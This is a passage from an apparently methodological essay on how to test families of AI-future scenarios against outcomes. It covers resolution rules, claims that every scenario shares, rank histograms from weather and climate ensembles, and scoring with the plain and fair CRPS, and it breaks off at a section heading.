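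*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. Not all the endings came from the original combinations. The Centre first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict, and added a lasting stand-off as a second ending after experts suggested it. Some scenarios share an opening until an event separates them. Each storyline stands for a group of similar futures, so this family is closer to the equal-regions reading than the British one is. But the groups needn't be equally probable, and the Centre never said they were.

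The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its scenarios from only two factors: AI advances exponentially or incrementally, and workers' readiness for it is widespread or limited. It keeps all four combinations, so it involves no selection.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
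| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The four futures are equally probable only in special cases, such as when both factors have even chances and don't affect each other. Suppose exponential progress has an even chance but is hard for workers to keep up with. Widespread readiness might then have a 30 per cent chance if progress is exponential and 70 per cent if it is incremental. Supercharged Progress and Stalled Progress would each have a probability of 15 per cent, and the other two futures 35 per cent each.

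*Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) describes a formal method for searching a very large number of combinations for a small set of scenarios that is both plausible and diverse. Because the method is formal, other people can repeat the selection and see what it left out. The chosen scenarios still aren't random draws, because the method picks each one partly for being unlike the others.

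### What the issuers say about likelihood

| Family | Construction | Words on likelihood | Strongest reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Random draws | Gives probabilities, adjusted by hand | Exchangeability, if the model is right |
| EleutherAI | Random draws | "Plausible futures: sampled model trajectories" | Exchangeability, if the model is right |
| appliedAI Institute | One assumption varied | 5%, 50% and 45% | Regions, but unequal ones |
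| Government Office for Science | Combination and selection | "outside the scope of this report" | Non-exclusion |
| Centre for Future Generations | Combination and selection | "we ultimately chose not to do so" | Non-exclusion |
| World Economic Forum | Two factors combined | "four plausible futures" | Non-exclusion |

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. Omitting likelihoods doesn't amount to calling the scenarios equally plausible, so an evaluator who weighted them equally would be adding that assumption.

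Issuers also unintentionally reveal opinions about likelihood. The Government Office for Science says in its key findings that it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030. But in Open Frontier, one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. This suggests the office considers Open Frontier less likely than a future in which the market stays concentrated, though it gives no probabilities.

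### From a story to a question

To test a family, an evaluator needs questions with answers that people on both sides of an argument would accept. Scenarios contain many claims, but few are ready to use as such questions. In the Plateau scenario by Özcan and colleagues, accountants rely daily on financial AI agents by late 2025, but an evaluator can't check this without knowing how many accountants are meant and in which countries. Developers in the scenario also train the largest public models with well over 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) by mid-2026. This claim has a number and a date, but it lacks a source to check it against because AI companies seldom publish how much computing they use.

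A resolution rule fills these gaps by specifying in advance which published figure will settle the question, on what date, and what happens if the publisher revises the figure or stops producing it. Some issuers have written part of such a rule. The Centre for Future Generations defines its factor for open-weight models as the public release of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Its factor for a safety agreement requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to accept binding limits on AI development. Other definitions are harder to use. One factor is whether anybody knows a method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work, and experts could disagree about that for years.

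The World Economic Forum lists eight indicators and gives a baseline for seven of them, including 5 per cent for global unemployment and 1.5 per cent for annual growth in labour productivity. But its table gives only the direction in which each indicator would move by 2030, and the Forum calls these directions illustrative. Even productivity growth of 1.51 per cent would count as a rise, so the evaluator has to set a minimum change.

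The choice of measure can also make the test uninformative. For AI capability, the Forum uses the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a benchmark of questions that combine text and images. The baseline is 84.2 out of 100, so the score can rise by at most 15.8 points. With so little room to rise, it can hardly distinguish exponential from incremental progress.

The table below shows what an evaluator might write down for four claims.

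| Claim | Members that imply it | Source and date | What the rule must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all code (Government Office for Science) | Probably all five | No standard source; end of 2030 | Whose code counts, and whether 90% is "nearly all" |
| Wage inequality widens (World Economic Forum) | All four | International Labour Organization, ratio of earnings in the top and bottom tenths (16.8 at baseline); 2030 | The smallest rise that counts |
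| Consumer confidence falls below 44 (World Economic Forum) | The Age of Displacement | Ipsos index (48.8 at baseline); 2030 | One month below 44, or the average for the year |
| Anyone can download a model trained with over 10²⁷ operations (Centre for Future Generations) | Some | Epoch AI's database of models; end of 2029 | Whether an outside estimate of the computing is enough |

No single question captures a scenario, so in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock recommend linking scenarios to forecasts through clusters of questions. Each question is narrow enough to have a clear answer, and together the answers indicate whether events are moving towards one scenario or another, often years before the scenarios' final dates.

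A survey of AI forecasts for 2025 worked much like such a cluster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". *AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI first takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), respondents expected a score of 88 per cent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with checked problems, but the best score was 81. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, predicting only about half of what the companies earned. A single question about either capability or revenue would have been misleading about whether events were running ahead of expectations.

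### Claims that every member shares

Once the questions are written, the evaluator should separate those on which members differ from those that every member answers the same way. When members differ on a question, most outcomes will match at least one of them. For example, consumer confidence could fall below 44 or stay above it without refuting the Forum's family. But if a shared claim turns out false, every member is wrong for the same reason. Shared claims are therefore a family's boldest predictions, though readers tend to notice the differences first.

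If the outcome is exchangeable with the members of a family, there is a limit on how often all the members will share a feature that the outcome lacks. In a family of four, if exactly one of the five (the four members and the outcome) lacks a feature, it is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that all four members have the feature and the outcome lacks it is therefore at most 1 in 5. With 50 members the chance is at most 1 in 51, so a false shared claim is mild evidence against a family of four but strong evidence against a family of 50.

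This limit doesn't apply to families made by combination and selection. Their shared claims still matter, because a ministry that tests a plan against every member never considers a world where a shared claim is false. In both scenarios where AI progress slows, the Government Office for Science has AI writing nearly all code by 2030. AI presumably writes at least as much in the other three scenarios, where it is more capable. A plan for training programmers could pass all five tests and still fail if people continue to write a third of the code.

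Issuers sometimes state their shared claims openly. The appliedAI Institute lists "base conditions" that apply whichever projection comes true. One is that quantum computing will not materially affect AI capabilities within the 36 months. The institute assigns probabilities to its projections but treats this condition as certain.

More often the evaluator has to find the shared claims by comparing the texts. In all four of the World Economic Forum's futures, AI displaces more workers and inequality widens, even in Co-Pilot Economy, where people mostly see AI as an opportunity. In that future, however, wage gaps narrow slightly among middle- and high-skilled workers. If inequality were measured only among those workers, the four futures would differ on whether it widens.

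A shared claim deserves less weight if it was already true when the scenarios were published. *AI 2027* described companies training their AI systems to follow a written specification, but the AI Futures Project later gave itself little credit for this because companies were already doing it when the scenario came out. A claim is bold only if well-informed outsiders would have given it a fairly low probability on the day of publication.

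Other shared features come from the design of the family. None of the five scenarios in the first British set includes action by the UK government, but the office never predicted inaction. In the Centre for Future Generations' selection, powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse, but the Centre expressly declined to call the alternative unlikely. If events turn out differently, it would be unfair to score these features as failed predictions, but the evaluator can still report that the family does not cover the outcome.

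### Fixing the test before the outcome

An evaluator who writes the questions after learning the outcome can make almost any family pass or fail, even unintentionally. Evaluators should therefore record the questions, the resolution rules, the method of combining the answers and the exact version of the family before the outcome is known.

The version matters because issuers revise their work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, about three months after the AI Futures Model came out. He did this partly because of new data on time horizons and partly because his judgement changed. The latest AI systems impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. The December and April sets of runs are different families, so a success for one does not count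 as a success for the other.

Publication dates need similar care. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025. The family deserves some credit for anticipating developments in 2024 if we evaluate it from 2023, but none if we evaluate it from 2025, when those developments were already known. I would start from when the issuer stopped changing the content, if there is evidence of that date. The Centre for Future Generations gives such a date, April 2025, three months before it published its scenarios.

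### How grading a single scenario differs

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario *AI 2027* by measuring how fast each quantity had moved in 2025 compared with the scenario. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, so scores rose about a fifth as much as predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, more than the predicted 18 billion. Overall, the group put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

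This figure depends on how one combines the results. The group averaged across categories of prediction and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. The group prefers the category figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less central to AI progress. That argument is reasonable, and the group chose the less flattering result, but the choice would be more convincing if the group had announced the method in 2025.

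The result for time horizons shows why a record has to contain numbers. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the path in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. AI progress was therefore either slightly faster than predicted or about a third slower, depending on which path counts as the prediction. The group also had to adjust the comparison because METR had since changed its set of test tasks.

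It makes sense to calculate a pace for *AI 2027* because the group offered it as a forecast. The first step of its method is to write down in detail "how you think the future will go". The label "best guess" is a little generous, since the scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, while Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030. But readers still knew which path the group had put forward and could compare it with events.

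An unranked family has no such path, and averaging the pace over its members gives a misleading result. In the invented family of data-centre paths, actual electricity use rises by 19 TWh, from 15 to 34. Path A has a rise of only 5 TWh, so the actual pace was 3.8 times the path's. For B, C and D the ratios are 1.27, 0.76 and 0.54. Electricity use grew slightly more slowly than the mean of the four paths, which ends at 35 TWh, but the average ratio of 1.59 suggests that it grew far faster than the family allowed for. The slowest path dominates the average because its predicted rise is so small, so an issuer could change the verdict on the whole family by making that one path a little slower or faster.

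## Testing where the outcome falls among the members

If the outcome and the N members are all random draws from the same distribution, with no ties, the outcome is equally likely to have any of N + 1 ranks. It falls outside the range of the members only when it ranks lowest or highest, so the chance of this is 2/(N + 1). With four paths, for example, the chance is two in five.

| Members | Chance that the outcome falls outside the range |
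|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 19 | 10% |
| 39 | 5% |
| 40 | 4.9% |

This result holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It holds even if all the members depend on the same unknown rate of economic growth, as long as the outcome depends on it in the same way.

Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if, under it, a result at least as extreme as the one observed had a chance of 5 per cent or less. If very high and very low outcomes both count as extreme, an evaluator testing one quantity can't reject a family at that level unless it has at least 39 members. An evaluator who announces in advance that only high outcomes will count needs at least 19. Families of four or five scenarios are far too small. The IPCC's 40 emissions scenarios would be just enough, but they weren't exchangeable with the outcome.

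Ranks also don't measure distance. In the invented family of paths for data-centre electricity, which end at 20, 30, 40 and 50 TWh, an outcome of 51 TWh has the same rank as one of 500. Most people would find 500 far more damaging to the claim, but the evaluator needs a further assumption to say how much more. If the paths and the outcome were independent draws from one normal distribution, the 95 per cent prediction interval would extend up to about 81 TWh. An outcome of 500 would then refute the claim, although it might be only the assumption of a normal distribution that is wrong.

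### Counting ranks over many cases

With many families made by the same process, an evaluator can check whether the ranks are uniform. Weather forecasters have done this since the 1990s with a chart called a rank histogram:

1. Collect cases in which a family of N members has a known outcome.
2. In each case, sort the members and the outcome together and record the outcome's rank.
3. Count how often each of the N + 1 ranks occurs, and draw a bar for each count.
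4. Compare the bars with the height they would have if all ranks were equally common.

Suppose the institute has published families of four paths for 20 countries, and the five ranks occur 7, 2, 2, 2 and 7 times, against an expected 4 each. A chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences from 4 and divides by 4, gives 7.5. Perfect families would produce a value at least that high about 11 per cent of the time. A second test counts only the outcomes that fell outside the range of their family. There were 14, against an expected 8, and perfect families would produce 14 or more only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The second test is more sensitive because it checks for one particular fault, but it is fair only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the ranks.

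The shape of the histogram gives a clue to what is wrong.

| Shape | Usual reading | Something else that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The spread is right | Several faults that cancel out |
| U-shaped | The families are too narrow | Errors in measuring the outcome, or families that are too high in some cases and too low in others |
| Domed | The families are too wide | Members chosen to cover the extremes |
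| Sloping down from rank 1 | The members are too high | An unrepresentative set of cases |
| Sloping up from rank 1 | The members are too low | An unrepresentative set of cases |

A flat histogram is weaker evidence than it looks. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable ensembles can produce one. His example combined forecasts with opposite biases and forecasts that were too wide. These invented counts for 60 families of four paths show how that works:

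| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families that are too high | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 families that are too low | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 families that are too wide | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| All 60 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Every family has a fault, yet the total is perfectly flat. Without the wide families, the counts would be 10, 7, 6, 7 and 10. Many readers would mistake this U shape for a sign that the families were too narrow, an error Hamill also warned about.

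Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe a more systematic version of the problem. The institute's paths could be too high for countries where use grows fast, too low for countries where it grows slowly, and somewhat too far apart everywhere. In the right proportions, these faults cancel out and the histogram over all countries is flat. Dirkson and Buehner produced this effect in simulations with normal distributions and argue that it can plausibly occur in operational weather forecasts. They also warn that adjusting the spread to fix the histogram can make forecasts worse.

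Their alternative is to check three conditions directly over many cases. The members and the outcome should have the same long-run mean and the same long-run variance, and the correlation between two members should equal the correlation between a member and the outcome. The exaggerating institute's paths fail the second condition because they vary more from country to country than actual use does.

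Splitting the cases into groups can also expose faults that cancel out when all the cases are pooled, but in small families the evaluator shouldn't group cases by the members' own values. When the few members for a case happen to be high, the outcome will usually be lower than they are, so even a perfect family would give a sloping histogram for such cases. It is safer to group countries by something known beforehand, such as past growth in electricity use.

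Hamill adds that a significance test requires cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. If one boom in AI raises electricity use in all 20 countries, the 20 ranks contain much less information than 20 independent ranks would.

A flat histogram also does not show that a family is useful. Weather maps picked at random from the past ten years would produce one too, as Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) note in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*.

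### Ties and errors in the outcome

The outcome sometimes equals one of the members, especially when the quantity is a count or is often zero. The usual rule, as given by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, is to break ties at random. If use in 2025 had been exactly 40 TWh, it would have tied with path C, and the evaluator would have tossed a coin to choose between ranks 3 and 4. Over many cases, this keeps the histogram of a good family flat.

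For a single case, random ranks can give silly results. Suppose all four members of a family have no binding AI treaty by 2030, and there is in fact no treaty. All five values are zero, so a random rank has a 40 per cent chance of being the lowest or the highest, even though every member was right. It makes more sense here to count the outcome as outside only if it is strictly above every member or strictly below every member. Ties can then only reduce the chance of falling outside below 2/(N + 1), so they can't cause a false rejection.

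Errors in measuring the outcome are more serious. Saetra and colleagues studied them with the Lorenz model, a chaotic system of three equations. They simulated 60,000 forecasts with 51 members each, in which the truth was exchangeable with the members, and the histogram was almost flat. When they added random errors to the outcomes, the histogram became strongly U-shaped and was hardly distinguishable from that of an ensemble that really was too narrow.

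The remedy is to add random errors to the members before ranking, of the same size as the errors in the measurements, so that the members represent possible measurements rather than possible true values. This made the histogram flat again. Saetra and colleagues also tested the remedy on real forecasts of wave height three days ahead, using almost three years of buoy measurements. With 51 members, 2/52 or 3.8 per cent of the measurements should fall outside the members' range, but more than 25 per cent did. After the correction, the figure fell below 10 per cent, so most of the apparent fault in the forecasts had come from errors in the buoy measurements.

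*Forecast verification*, the meteorologists' website, notes that people mostly ignore errors in observations, and that this is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the expected error of the forecast. In the invented family, neighbouring paths end 10 TWh apart, so an error of 1 TWh would rarely change the outcome's rank. If official estimates of data-centre use could be wrong by 10 TWh, the rank would mean very little. An evaluator could then add errors to the paths many times and report how often each rank occurs.

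### Ranking whole paths

A test at a single date can't show whether the members behave like real histories. Suppose the paths in a family jumped at random from year to year, while actual use changed smoothly. The outcome could have a typical rank every year without resembling any of the paths.

The solution is to reduce each path to one number, called a pre-rank, and then to rank the outcome's number among those of the members. If the members and the outcome are exchangeable, the rank is uniform whatever the number measures, provided the evaluator computes it in the same way for all of them. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, compare several methods, three of which are useful here:

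- The average rank is the mean of a path's ranks at the separate dates.
- Band depth measures how central a path is. At each date, one counts the pairs of other paths that have one member below it and one above it, and then averages over the dates.
- The minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of lines that connects a group of points, where each point represents one path. One leaves out each path in turn and measures the tree that connects the rest. If the tree is short without a path, that path was far from the others.

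If data centres had used 16 TWh of electricity in 2020 and 55 TWh in 2025, their use would have been below all four paths in 2020 and above all four in 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Average rank | Enclosing pairs | Tree without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 17 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35 |
| Path B | 20 | 30 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Path C | 24 | 40 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Path D | 28 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 38 |
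| Outcome | 16 | 55 | 3 | 0 | 32 |

The outcome is exactly in the middle of the five by average rank, because its two extreme positions cancel out, but it is the most unusual of the five by band depth and by the tree. This doesn't refute the family, because if the five paths are exchangeable, the outcome has a 1 in 5 chance of being the most unusual. With any single pre-rank, that chance falls to 5 per cent only when the family has 19 members. Trying several pre-ranks and reporting the worst result raises the chance of a false alarm, unless the evaluator allows for it.

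Each method misses some problems. Average ranks show whether the members are too high or too low, but opposite biases at different dates can cancel out. Band depth shows when the outcome is too far out, but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish a biased family from a narrow one. The tree has a similar limitation. It also depends on the units, so if one quantity is in TWh and another in thousands of jobs, the evaluator has to rescale them first.

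To find out what else the methods miss, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated ensembles of 19 paths that were right at every date but wrong in how values at different dates were related. When the relationship faded too quickly or too slowly over time, all the methods detected the error, the tree most clearly. When the true relationship rose and fell with the time between dates, average ranks were flat and missed the problem, while the tree detected it very well. When the true relationship persisted for much longer than in the ensemble, average ranks detected the problem very well and the tree missed it. No method was best in every case, so they recommend checking the individual dates first and then looking at several methods.

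They also tested real temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport, issued on 823 days for 12 times up to three days ahead. They first corrected the forecasts so that the histogram for each time was nearly flat. When they drew the forecast errors independently for each time and joined the values into paths, the histogram of average ranks was U-shaped, because real errors persist from one time to the next. When they drew the errors jointly, using correlations from past data, the histogram was close to flat.

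### Scenarios of wind power

Power grid operators use families of scenarios for wind power over the coming hours. Pinson and Girard (2012), in *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, object that people almost always evaluate these scenarios one hour at a time and overlook how the hours depend on each other.

Girard and Pinson (2014), in *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, compared three sets of 51 paths, each path covering up to 72 hours. One set came from a weather ensemble, and the other two came from a statistical model in which the link between hours faded either slowly or quickly. All three sets had the same distribution at every hour, so an hour-by-hour histogram couldn't tell them apart, but the tree partly could. For the set with the quickly fading link, one of the 52 ranks contained about 24 per cent of the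 cases, compared with an expected 2 per cent. They rejected that set but found it hard to choose between the other two.

A proper score for whole paths, where lower is better, was 1.130 for the weather ensemble, 1.146 for the slowly fading model and 1.164 for the quickly fading one. These differences are small, given a standard error of 0.014 for each score. But scoring the changes from one hour to the next gave 0.603, 0.613 and 0.771, which clearly showed that the quickly fading model was the worst.

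They also turned the paths into forecasts of events that matter to a grid operator, such as a swing of at least half the maximum output within 12 hours. The share of paths with such a swing is its forecast probability, which one can check against what happened. The weather ensemble and the slowly fading model were equally good at distinguishing when a swing was more or less likely, but their probabilities were not equally reliable. A scenario evaluator could use the same idea, for instance by ranking paths by their largest two-year rise in electricity use. Girard and Pinson caution that one can often find a measure that favours a given method, so the evaluator should choose the event in advance.

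### The test of the climate models

Researchers have used ranks to evaluate CMIP3, a collection of about two dozen climate models that the IPCC used in its 2007 assessment. Nobody drew these models at random. Different institutes had built them, and researchers called the collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consisted of whatever models were available. Many researchers worried that its range was too narrow.

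James Annan and Julia Hargreaves thought the worry came from a misreading. In a talk, *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (2011), they contrasted two views of the ensemble. On the "truth-centred" view, the models scatter around the truth, so their average should approach it as more models are added. On the other view, the truth is "statistically indistinguishable" from the models, which means it is exchangeable with them.

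If 20 models are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below the truth (the truth-centred view), the truth lies between the sixth and fifteenth values 96 per cent of the time. If the truth is exchangeable with the models, it lies there only 43 per cent of the time. Annan (2010), in *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, applied both views to the models' climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The truth-centred view gave a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 3.4°C, which he considered absurdly narrow. Exchangeability gave 2.1 to 4.4°C.

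Annan and Hargreaves tested exchangeability by ranking observations of present-day surface temperature, rainfall and sea-level air pressure among the models' values. The rank histograms showed small but statistically significant departures from flatness. The histograms were slightly domed, so the ensemble was, if anything, too wide.

A reader of Annan's account replied that an observation far from the models' average didn't refute the truth-centred view, because observations include natural variations that averaging the models removes. Annan answered that this was another reason the view couldn't work, and that natural variations matter little in long-term averages.

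The more serious limitation is that the test used the present climate, which the model builders already knew, unlike the climate of 2100. Annan acknowledged that the evidence gave no particular cause for concern, but that the result didn't show the models' predictions were good. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan later defended the models' broad predictions, such as warming of around 2 to 4°C over this century depending on emissions, but found little evidence that predictions at fine spatial scales could be trusted.

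In later tests on the present climate, CMIP5, the next generation of models, gave results similar to CMIP3's. Ensembles made by changing the settings of a single model tended to be too narrow, which suggests that varying assumptions within one model leaves out much of the uncertainty. CMIP3 did less well on local temperature trends since 1950 than on average climate, though the trend test covered only one period and had to use different locations as its cases. Tests on climates of the distant past included too few models to give any statistically significant result.

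### Families chosen to be diverse

All these tests compare the ranks with a flat histogram, which is the right standard only if the members resemble random draws. Weather forecasters commonly interpret their members that way, as Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012) note in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*, but scenario writers who choose their members for diversity can't do the same.

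In the British exercise of 2023, where experts kept five of 13 candidates, the selection affects the shape of the histogram as well as the chance of landing inside the range. If the candidates and the outcome had been exchangeable, the ranks would have had these probabilities:

| Which five the experts keep | Below all five | In each of the four gaps | Above all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 17% | 17% | 17% |
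| The highest, the lowest and three others at random | 7% | 21% | 7% |
| The five in the middle | 36% | 7% | 36% |

The histogram in the second row is domed even though the candidates were perfect, so the dome does not prove that the families are too wide. A flat histogram from families chosen this way would be a bad sign, because it would mean that outcomes fell outside the family's range more than twice as often as they should.

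The same goes for a family on the equal-regions reading. If each of four paths sits at the median of a region with a 25 per cent chance, the outcome falls below all of them 12.5 per cent of the time and above all of them just as often. It therefore falls outside their range 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for four random draws.

An evaluator who knows the selection procedure can use simulation to find the rank histogram that a good family of this type should produce. In the British case, this would mean drawing 14 values from a model, setting one aside as the outcome, applying the selection procedure to the other 13, recording the outcome's rank among the selected values, and repeating this many times. A vote by experts is hard to simulate, though.

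Even without such a simulation, an outcome beyond all the members counts more heavily against writers who tried to include the extremes than 2/(N + 1) implies, and an outcome inside the range earns them less credit. The size of these adjustments depends on the candidates they had to choose from. It also depends on the quantity being tested. Experts who choose scenarios for their differences in AI capability may end up with five similar figures for unemployment, and the range for unemployment could then be too narrow even though the family as a whole looks diverse.

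## Scoring the family as an equal-weight probability forecast

An evaluator who wants distance to count as well as rank can take "equally plausible" literally, give each of the N members a probability of 1/N, and score the result like any other probability forecast. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the mean distance from the members to the outcome minus half the mean distance between members:

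CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The x's are the members and y is the outcome. The double sum runs over all N² pairs, including each member paired with itself. The score has the same units as the quantity, and a lower score is better.

Suppose four scenarios put the share of companies using AI agents in 2030 at 20, 30, 45 and 70 per cent, and the actual share is 50 per cent. The scenarios miss by 30, 20, 5 and 20 points, so the mean miss is 18.75 points. The mean distance between scenarios is 20.63 points, taken over all 16 ordered pairs, including each scenario paired with itself. The CRPS is the mean miss minus half the mean distance between scenarios, or 18.75 − 10.31 = 8.44 points.

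The distance term is smaller when members are closer to the outcome. If it were the whole score, an issuer would do best to show no uncertainty and put all four members at the median. The spread term compensates for this, and subtracting exactly half the mean distance between members makes the score proper. Spread in the wrong place still worsens the score. Moving the highest member from 70 to 90 would raise the distance term by 5 points but the spread term by only 3.75. For a single forecast, the spread term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error.

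The CRPS is also a sum of Brier scores. For any level of adoption, one can ask whether the actual share is at or below it and use the share of members at or below it as the forecast probability. Adding up the squared errors over all levels gives the same 8.44:

| Levels of adoption | Share of members at or below | Is the outcome at or below? | Squared error | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
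| 20 to 30% | 0.25 | No | 0.0625 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 30 to 45% | 0.50 | No | 0.25 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 45 to 50% | 0.75 | No | 0.5625 | 5 | 2.81 |
| 50 to 70% | 0.75 | Yes | 0.0625 | 20 | 1.25 |

Levels below the outcome contribute 7.19 of the 8.44 points, so most of the penalty comes from members that were too low.

### Draws or a complete distribution

If the members are random draws, the plain CRPS penalizes them too heavily. For a family of four, the spread term averages the distances over 16 pairs, and four of these pair a member with itself, which lowers the average because their distance is zero. When the members and the outcome come from the same distribution, the expected score of N draws is higher than the distribution's own by a fraction 1/N, which is 25 per cent for four draws.

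An issuer could reduce this penalty by understating the uncertainty. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, studied scores that remove this incentive. He considered an outcome and members drawn from normal distributions with the same mean. With four members, he calculated that the plain CRPS is best on average when the members' distribution has only 0.63 times the true spread, compared with 0.79 times for eight members.

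The fair CRPS leaves out the pairs of a member with itself by dividing by N(N − 1) instead of N²:

fair CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Fair scoring raises the adoption family's spread term from 10.31 to 13.75 and lowers its score from 8.44 to 5.00. This can change which forecast scores better. A rival's single forecast of 43 per cent would have missed by 7 points, which beats the family's plain score but not its fair one. The effect is usually smaller in larger families. In two sets of seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro found that fair scores were about 5 per cent lower than plain ones and the ranking was unchanged.

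The fair score suits families that the issuer drew at random from a model, such as the AI Futures Project's simulation runs. It estimates how good the underlying distribution is and allows comparisons between families of different sizes. The plain score suits a family meant as a complete distribution rather than a sample from one. *Ensemble forecasts*, the guide to the forecast evaluation package scoringrules, explains that the package uses the plain score by default because decision-makers have only the members to work with. The guide also points out an awkward implication, that the family then gives no probability to adoption above 70 per cent.

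The plain score also suits the equal-regions reading. Ferro cites a result by Jochen Bröcker that an issuer who chooses the values of four members gets the best expected plain score by placing them at the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles, which are the medians of four equally likely regions. The fair score would give such an issuer a bad incentive to move the outer members to the limits of what is possible. By one of the formulas in the scoringrules guide, the best places would be the 0th, 33rd, 67th and 100th percentiles.

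With few members, the fair score can also be unaffected by where some of them lie. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) notes that if all members but one equal the outcome, the last one can be anywhere without changing the score. In a family of four, the positions of the outer two members don't matter when the outcome falls between the middle two. The fair score is then a sixth of the gap between the middle two. If actual adoption had been 40 per cent, the family would have scored 2.5 whether its highest member was 70 or 100. One remedy is to blend the two scores. With a weight of 95 per cent on the fair score, the adoption family would get 5.17 for the original outcome.

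The Government Office for Science chose its scenarios for diversity, so they are neither draws nor a complete distribution, and the argument for the fair score doesn't apply to them. The same problem arose in weather research when *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compared families of 200 and 10 forecasts. The 200 were not exchangeable, which ruled out the fair score, so the researchers replaced them with 10 of their quantiles and used the plain score. This made the sizes equal but favoured the thinned set, because evenly spaced quantiles get the best plain score.

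Members that share assumptions are harder to score fairly. For yes-or-no questions, Ferro gives a fair score for members that are all equally correlated with one another. With four members and a correlation of 0.5, the correction to the plain score is five times as large as for independent draws. He also shows that no useful fair score exists for some other kinds of dependence. Issuers rarely state the type of dependence, and the evaluator would have to know it in advance, because estimating the correlation from the family under test makes the score unfair again.

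### Why the logarithmic score needs more than points

Another popular score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The adoption family, taken as four points, gives no probability to 50 per cent, so its score is infinitely bad. Almost every family of points would get the same score, so a near miss couldn't be distinguished from an absurd one. Capping the penalty doesn't solve this. FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge, cut off its logarithmic scores at −10 (on a version where higher is better), and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the truncated score is no longer proper.

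The usual solution is to smooth the members by replacing each point with a small bell curve, but someone then has to choose the width of the curves. Suppose a rival family has adoption at 35, 40, 60 and 65 per cent. These are the logarithmic scores of the two families for the outcome of 50 per cent (lower is better):

| Smoothing | 20, 30, 45, 70 | 35, 40, 60, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| A normal curve around each member, standard deviation 3 points | 4.79 | 8.27 |
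| A normal curve around each member, standard deviation 10 points | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| One normal curve fitted to all four members | 4.08 | 3.61 |

The first family wins easily with narrow curves because it has a member at 45, but the rival wins with wide ones. Neither set of scenarios indicates which width is right, so the evaluator's choice decides the result. Ferro points out that scoring an ensemble after converting it into a probability distribution tests the conversion as well as the ensemble. The logarithmic score works well when the issuer has published a full distribution. When the issuer has published only points, the CRPS is safer, and here it favours the rival in both versions, by 5.63 to 8.44 and by 3.33 to 5.00.

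### Linear or logarithmic scale

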